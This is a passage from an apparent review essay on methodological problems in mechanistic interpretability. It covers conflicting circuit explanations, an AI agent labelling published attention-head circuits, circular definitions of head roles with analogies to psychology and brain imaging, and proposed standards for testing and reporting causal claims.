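In another test, the researchers swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words, and the model almost always gave the answer that belonged to the inserted state. This is good evidence that the model treats rare and common words alike, but the test doesn't compare one extracted circuit with another, because the researchers made the swaps in the whole model.

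The two studies also compared circuits of very different quality. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only 51% of sentences, while the best group reached 95%. In the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, every circuit from a model with more than 70 million parameters kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The search methods differed too. Mahale used methods that estimate the importance of connections from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods at the same circuit sizes, it recovered 2 to 15% of the accuracy of all but the smallest model, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC.

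Both findings could therefore be correct. Reasonable settings can produce contradictory circuits, some of which hardly perform the task, while the circuits from repeated runs of one good method may differ only in unnecessary connections. Researchers could test this explanation by grouping the accurate circuits from Mahale's collection by size and checking whether they share a core that is sufficient for the task.

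### Many explanations for a handful of neurons

In a small enough network, researchers can list every possible circuit instead of searching for one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logical functions, such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

An invented network with four hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Its inputs A and B are each 0 or 1:

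- Neuron $u$ is 1 when only A is true.
- Neuron $v$ is 1 when only B is true.
- Neuron $h$ is A + B.
- Neuron $k$ is 1 when both are true.

The output is $u + v + h - 2k$, and any value above 0.5 counts as true.

| A | B | Whole network | Only $u$ and $v$ | Only $h$ and $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answer in all four cases, so each is a perfect circuit, yet the pairs share no neurons. They also suggest different algorithms. The first pair checks for "A but not B, or B but not A", and the second checks for "at least one, but not both".

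Researchers can know the circuit and still disagree about what its neurons do. Neuron $h$, for example, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A researcher who sets a threshold between 0 and 1 would say that it detects at least one true input, while one who sets it between 1 and 2 would say that it detects two. Both interpretations are consistent with every output of a circuit with all four neurons.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement them. To test each match, they changed the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

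As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not make the interpretation unique.

Some of these explanations are compatible. In the four-neuron example, both pairs contribute to the output, so a complete explanation includes both. Describing one circuit is wrong only if a researcher presents it as the only mechanism. Different readings of the same neuron are harder to reconcile, because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same activity.

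Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If researchers want to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different quantities but make the same predictions. But if researchers want to know what a particular head does, the choice between explanations matters. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation by several complementary criteria.

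These networks are tiny and have no attention heads. The researchers also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. The problem therefore isn't confined to logic puzzles, though this result doesn't provide an estimate for language models.

### An AI agent labels six published circuits

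After researchers find a circuit, they decide what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, repeat this step for six published circuits. The agent received the circuits' components but not their roles. The circuits had 143 components in total and came from GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, Pythia-160M and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model.

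For each component, the agent inspected attention patterns and outputs, proposed several hypotheses, and designed new prompts and patching experiments to choose between them. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to those in the original papers.

Agreement with the human labels was fairly high but usually not perfect. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results in one step, did about as well. This suggests that the agent's extra experiments brought it little closer to the published answers, although they may have improved its explanations in ways the comparison could not detect.

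The agreement is weak evidence that the human labels are right, because the agent may have learned them in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads by number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports would not have suspected that it had seen the circuit before.

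To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance on the IOI task changed little until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell substantially. Claude was therefore using the evidence, since the noise would not have affected its performance if it had relied on memory alone. It is less clear why smaller amounts of noise had little effect, because Claude could have been filling gaps from memory or picking out a pattern that was still visible.

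A model can guess a published mechanism without remembering it. Claude did not recognise a task about which object is in which box, but it still described a mechanism similar to the published one. Such a task has a limited number of plausible solutions, so a model could describe the mechanism correctly without relying on the experiments.

Some disagreements exposed problems with the human labels. Tigges and colleagues had identified L2H6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages from the Pile, the model's training data. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

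The label could be correct for the IOI task but misleading as a general description, if L2H6 reliably attends to the previous token at the position that matters in IOI sentences and does something else in ordinary text. Whether a head qualifies for the label also depends on the measure. A head that puts most attention on the previous token 42% of the time could easily give it an average weight above 0.20, the cut-off Bayat Makou and colleagues used for previous-token heads.

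Because published labels can be wrong or memorised, Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't use them. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped the QK circuits of each pair of heads, then the OV circuits, and used the average change in the predictions as the distance between the heads. A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, it is

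$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to heads in the same group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and well separated, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
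| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups fit much better than random ones, so the role names capture something about how the heads behave. But their scores are low in absolute terms, and heads with the same role name are often far from interchangeable. This may be partly because heads in different layers receive different inputs, so swapping two heads could disrupt the model even when both do the same job.

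### Two explanations of group multiplication

Human teams can also reach different conclusions about the same behaviour. The best-known case involves small networks trained to multiply elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. For example, the six ways to rearrange three cups form a group, where multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Each network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and must output their product $ab$.

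Suppose $b$ moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. If $a$ then swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, the first cup ends up where it started and the other two have swapped places.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained the networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On this account, the network turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

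$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where tr is the trace and $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$. For the cups, $\rho$ can be a 3-by-3 table with a 1 wherever a cup moves from one position to another. The trace then counts the cups that end up where they started after undoing $c$ and performing $b$ and $a$. The right answer scores 3, because the moves cancel out. Three of the wrong answers score 1 and the other two score 0.

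Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the networks in terms of cosets. The rearrangements that leave the first cup in place form a subgroup of the full group. Those that move it to position 2 form a coset of that subgroup, and those that move it to position 3 form another. A network could solve the task by tracking which cosets the inputs belong to. In the example, $b$ moves the first cup to position 2 and $a$ moves it back to position 1, which narrows the answer to the two rearrangements, out of six, that leave the first cup in place. The second cup goes to position 3 and stays there, which leaves one possible answer.

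The two accounts describe different steps, but their mathematics is closely related. Each 1 in the cup matrix records where one cup goes, which is the same information as membership of a coset. The weights of a network that tracks cosets will therefore resemble parts of a representation, and a researcher can find representations in them even if the network never multiplies matrices. Such a finding fits both accounts, and only a test of the intermediate steps could distinguish them.

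In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for common standards. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. A third study, by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025), placed them in a single framework. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both explanations were partly right, but that differences in method had prevented a direct comparison.

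This comparison is less controlled than the one between the competing lists for GPT-2 small, which all describe the same published weights. Networks for group multiplication are small enough for anyone to train, and each team seems to have trained its own. Separate training runs can divide the same task differently among their heads, so two correct analyses of different networks need not match. The partial reconciliation suggests that differences between the networks do not fully explain the disagreement.

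Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and revise their posts at any time. Over time, useful checks would become shared guidelines, such as testing a method on random networks or on several kinds of altered prompt. Auditors could also trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. They stress that passing such checks should not count as proof that a study is right.

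A list of good practices would probably not have resolved the group multiplication dispute, because both teams could have followed it and still disagreed. Giving them the same trained network and asking them to predict the effects of the same interventions would have been more informative.

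## When the definition of a head is circular

Teams can agree about a head only because the way they defined or tested its role guaranteed the result. Calling a result circular can mean three things. The head's label may mean no more than the score used to assign it. Researchers may use the same data to select a head and to confirm its role. Or they may adjust a new criterion until it reproduces an earlier team's list of heads, then cite the match as confirmation.

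### Labels that only restate a score

If "induction head" means a head with a high prefix-matching score, then "induction heads match prefixes" is true by definition. No experiment could refute it, and measuring the same heads again would only make the score more precise.

Operationalism is the view that a measurement fully defines a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces it to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Bridgman had practical reasons to think about measurement. His equipment produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and he had to devise new gauges because all known ones failed at those pressures.

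Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that different measuring operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. He allowed a shared name for convenience if the operations gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he didn't think this agreement proved the concepts were the same.

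Induction heads roughly meet Bridgman's condition. Elhage and colleagues defined them by mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour. The two kinds of score correlated well in small attention-only models, where both could be computed, but only the behavioural score is available in large models. Retrieval heads do not meet the condition. The copying and query-focused criteria can both be applied to Llama-3.1-8B, but Zhang and colleagues found that the top 32 heads under each criterion had only eight in common.

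The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would produce an endless number of concepts. Applied strictly to attention heads, it would make prefix matching on two copies of a sequence a different property from prefix matching on four copies. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a measurement defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the measurement is valid.

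Interpretability researchers ask whether prefix-matching scores capture induction. When Şahin and colleagues penalised a model for high prefix-matching scores, the scores fell but the model still repeated random sequences. Saying that the model evaded the penalty makes sense only if induction is something more than the score. Bridgman, who wrote that a concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations, later conceded that this statement went too far when taken out of context.

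Defining a head by its score is harmless as long as the important claims go beyond the definition. Later psychologists used operational definitions this way, as provisional tools for picking out what they wanted to study. The claim that heads that match prefixes also copy goes beyond the definition because it can be false, and it was false for six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with Hapax.

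### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to test a measure when no single operation defines what it is supposed to measure. For example, if hunger means the body's need for food, the time since an animal last ate is an imperfect measure of it, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

Their solution was to test the measure against a network of laws that connect the concept to other concepts and to observations. Suppose a test is meant to measure proneness to anxiety. People with high scores should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as tense. Scores on the test should have little to do with social class. If any of these predictions failed, the failure would count against either the test or the theory.

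On this account, two procedures can measure the same thing even if nobody can use both on the same object. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory because one theory covers both. A theory of induction heads could similarly justify using the name in large models, where researchers can't trace the weights. The theory would have to predict, for example, that the heads depend on previous-token heads and that removing them makes the model worse at repeating earlier text.

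Cronbach and Meehl also warned that people who accept different networks can't rely on the same validation. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them. The dispute over retrieval heads is partly a disagreement of this kind. Wu and colleagues used the term for heads that copy text, while Zhang and colleagues used it for heads that find relevant text, whether or not the model repeats it.

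In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few researchers have quantified construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned the idea into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate less, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity).

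A test of social intelligence from the 1930s failed on both counts. Three of its parts, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each part correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of a general mental alertness test that used the same kind of task. The scores depended more on the kind of task than on social intelligence.

The lists of retrieval heads show a similar pattern. In Tran and colleagues' lists for Llama-3.1-8B, the query-focused and contrastive criteria, which both measure attention to relevant documents, share 27 of their 32 heads. The contrastive list overlaps much less with the copying list. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as closer to reliability (getting the same result when a measurement is repeated) than to validity. The evidence that different roles belong to different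 heads is also mixed. Yin and Steinhardt's lists of induction and function-vector heads had few or no heads in common, but the typical head on either list also scored well above average for the other role.

### Bias heads and a label that cannot be separated

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines "bias heads", which are supposed to cause a model's social prejudices. DiffHeads, a published method for finding them, prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy and labels each answer fair or unfair. It then selects heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

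Alam repeated the procedure on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At first, the scores seemed to reflect the length of the answers, since unfair answers tend to be short. A ranking of heads based only on length had a correlation of −0.95 with the bias ranking in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama, and four further checks supported this explanation.

Alam then asked Qwen the same 60 questions with instructions to answer at length or in one short sentence, which produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. The heads stayed the same. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' score, while the fairness label correlated with the score at about 0.7. Alam had predicted that the heads would track length and not the label, and reports that the experiment refuted this.

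The result did not show that the heads track bias either. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the unfair label coincided with a mention of one of the groups, partly because an answer counted as unfair only if it named a group. No correlation in these data could therefore distinguish heads that respond to prejudice from heads that respond to words such as "men". Across all the answers, the wording of the instruction explained 64% of the variation in the score, more than length or the label did.

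Removing the supposed bias heads did not make either model fairer. The method was probably strong enough to detect an effect, since removing heads chosen for the opposite label reliably disrupted the models' refusals.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists faced a related problem in brain imaging. A scan measures activity at around 100,000 locations, and researchers often pick out the ones that respond as expected. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term "double dipping" for selecting locations and testing them on the same data when the test result depends on the selection. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

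To show how much damage circular analysis can do, researchers tried to work out from brain activity which of two tasks people were doing. They selected brain locations using all the data, then split the data to train and test a classifier. It was right more than 90% of the time, but so was a classifier trained and tested the same way on random numbers. When they selected locations without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the real data and the random numbers.

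The same thing would happen with attention heads. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gets a score drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.6 on average, and the seventh highest about 1.7. The top seven will average about 2.0, so they will look like a distinct group. If the same seven heads then get new random scores, their average will be about 0.

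Real scores contain both noise and real differences between heads. If both are roughly normal, the share of the selected heads' advantage that should remain on new data is

$$\frac{\sigma_{heads}^2}{\sigma_{heads}^2 + \sigma_{noise}^2 / n}$$

Here $\sigma_{heads}$ is the spread of the heads' true scores, $\sigma_{noise}$ is the variation between prompts, and $n$ is the number of prompts. If $\sigma_{heads}$ and $\sigma_{noise}$ are equal, half the advantage remains with one prompt and 99% with 100 prompts.

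Double dipping is often less serious for attention heads than for brain scans, because researchers can generate as many random sequences as they like, so a prefix-matching score can be nearly free of noise. Double dipping matters more when researchers measure the effects of ablation on only a few prompts, or choose a cut-off based on the result it gives, as *Spectral Probe-Circuits* did with Pythia 410M.

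Selection can also create the appearance of change. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who sort neurons by their activity before an experiment, then find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so their activity could rise without any real effect. The same problem could arise when researchers sort heads by their score at one training checkpoint and follow them to the next.

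Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small and some of the papers' main claims may not have depended on them. They recommend testing on independent data or using a test whose result would not depend on the selection if there were no real effect.

Repeating a measurement on new data of the same kind corrects only for noise. In Alam's study, bias rankings from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, but it was still unclear what the rankings measured. An independent test of a head's role has to use a different measure as well as different prompts. Alam notes that an earlier team recognised this, so it selected heads by their effect on one test of bias and evaluated them with another.

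### Four kinds of evidence for a head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked how much a head can pass without carrying the computation that researchers attribute to it. The study distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

1. Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
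3. Repair: after removing the head, researchers restore its original output on the same prompt, and the damage goes away.
4. Transfer: researchers move the head's output to a prompt that asks for a different computation, and the model performs the original one instead.

The transfer test is the hardest to pass. Suppose one prompt asks for the time three hours after 4:00 and another asks for the time three hours before. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its output from the first prompt to the second should make the model give 7:00 a higher probability than 1:00.

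Quirke's worked example is a set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selected because removing them damaged answers to questions like these more than answers to other questions.

| Evidence | Result for time arithmetic in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486. |
| Decodability | Classifiers identified the kind of question from Qwen's selected heads with 77 to 91% accuracy. |
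| Repair | Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, at the question's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. |
| Transfer | Moving L0H0's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the rise was 1.338. |

A drop of 1.875 means the probability of the right answer fell to about 15% of its original value. The necessity figures come from the search that selected the heads, which used only 25 questions of each kind, so selection may have exaggerated them somewhat. The gap is probably too large for selection to explain all of it.

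Restoring a head's output at every position would undo the ablation and so repair all the damage by construction, which makes the repair result less impressive. The contrast between 82% and 6% is more informative, because it shows that the model depends on L0H0 while it processes the question and hardly at all while it produces the answer.

The rise of 1.209 corresponds to a more than threefold increase in probability, but it can't be due to an instruction to add. The rise was even larger in the control, where the prompts differed in their wording or numbers and not in the operation. Without this control, the result would look like successful transfer. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. L0H0 apparently carries broad information about the prompt.

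None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, head L25H12 looked like a good candidate for date questions, because restoring its output at the question's tokens repaired all the damage. But moving that output to the opposite question changed the relevant log-probability by only 0.001.

Despite these failures, a head could still carry a reusable computation. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It did not cover MLPs, and a computation could be spread across more heads than the test moved.

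The test may also be insensitive. To check it, Quirke added a known function vector to prompts that did not specify a task, and Qwen's success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers on addition and subtraction, and only one developed a compact internal state that could override the instruction. The test detected that state, making the model give the other operation's answer 94% of the time, up from 4%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The method can therefore work in a toy model, but this result does not show that it would detect such a state in the attention heads of a real one.

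Transfer is not the right test for every role either, because a head that helps a model read the question can be useful without carrying an instruction from one prompt to another. But copying heads should transfer a name, given their role. Dahiya and Blondin tested this with their name swap, and the sets of heads they selected passed.

### Criteria fitted to an earlier list

A new criterion usually has adjustable settings, such as the cut-off, the prompts and the number of top tokens to count. If a team adjusts these until the results match a published list of heads, the match shows only that the criterion was flexible enough to fit that list.

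A criterion that is unrelated to copying and labels 24 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random has a 7% chance of including at least two of the three name movers. If a team tries 20 independent criteria of this kind, there is a 78% chance that at least one will include two or more name movers. Real analyses can offer far more choices, since Mahale's seven settings gave 15,840 working combinations.

The earlier list can also influence the result without deliberate tuning. For example, when Claude labelled the IOI circuit for Haklay and colleagues, it could list the published name movers from memory.

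Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the old and new results share an assumption about the answer. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) makes a similar distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge. It compares new hypotheses with a benchmark model of what researchers already know. For name movers, the benchmark would be the published list, and a new test would have to predict something that the list does not.

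Fitting a new measure to an old one is still a reasonable way to begin. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists later explained why the mercury expanded. People now trust a thermometer over their hand when the two disagree. Intelligence tests similarly gained acceptance by agreeing with teachers' judgements, and psychologists later used them to question those judgements.

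People came to trust the thermometer this way because of its later successes rather than its initial agreement with touch. For attention heads, the most informative cases are those where a new criterion disagrees with an old list. Elhelo and Geva's successful check on the 15 name copiers outside Wang and colleagues' circuit is stronger evidence for their criterion than its recovery of the three known name movers.

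### Proposals for reporting and testing

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to state the assumptions behind causal claims, as papers in economics often do. They propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, or say what would count against it;
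5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the IOI circuit, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching doesn't activate other routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had tested something close to the first assumption, and their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. A rule like this would have required them to report that failure next to the causal claim it weakens.

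The evidence that papers omit such statements is uneven. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a dedicated section on assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. They also report finding no such section in a larger sample of 30, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had one.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might treat the new section as a formality. The section also wouldn't prevent every kind of circularity, because authors could list all their assumptions and still test heads on the same prompts they used to select them. Lan and colleagues propose a public review platform, which might help catch some of these cases after publication.

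Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing, but they recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region does. Ablating a head can mislead in a similar way when later components react to the change.

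Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then looking for predictions that differ between competing accounts. For example, heads L9H6 and L9H9 could both be induction heads by their scores, but Wang and colleagues call them name movers. In the Mary and John sentence, the final word, "to", also appears earlier, followed by "the", so an induction head should attend to "the", while a name mover should attend to "Mary". On average, the name movers gave most of their attention to the correct name, which favours the name mover label for this task.

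A non-circular test of a role needs the following:

- a description of the role that does not mention the score, with a result that would count against it;
- a list of heads and a cut-off that researchers fix before they see the test data;
- a measurement that the selection did not already determine;
- a comparison with similar heads, and with heads chosen for a rival role;
- a known positive case, to show that the test can detect the effect.

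A test like this can support the claim that a head plays a role in one task. To claim that the role describes everything the head does, researchers also need to test it on ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression.

Dahiya and Blondin came close to this design. They used separate prompts to select the heads, construct the replacement outputs and measure the effects. In the first round of selection, they considered only whether replacing a head helped the model, not by how much. Replacing heads that pass such a screen will probably also make a difference on new prompts, so that result is only a modest test. The swap is a better test of copying because the screen did not require the heads' output to follow a swapped name.
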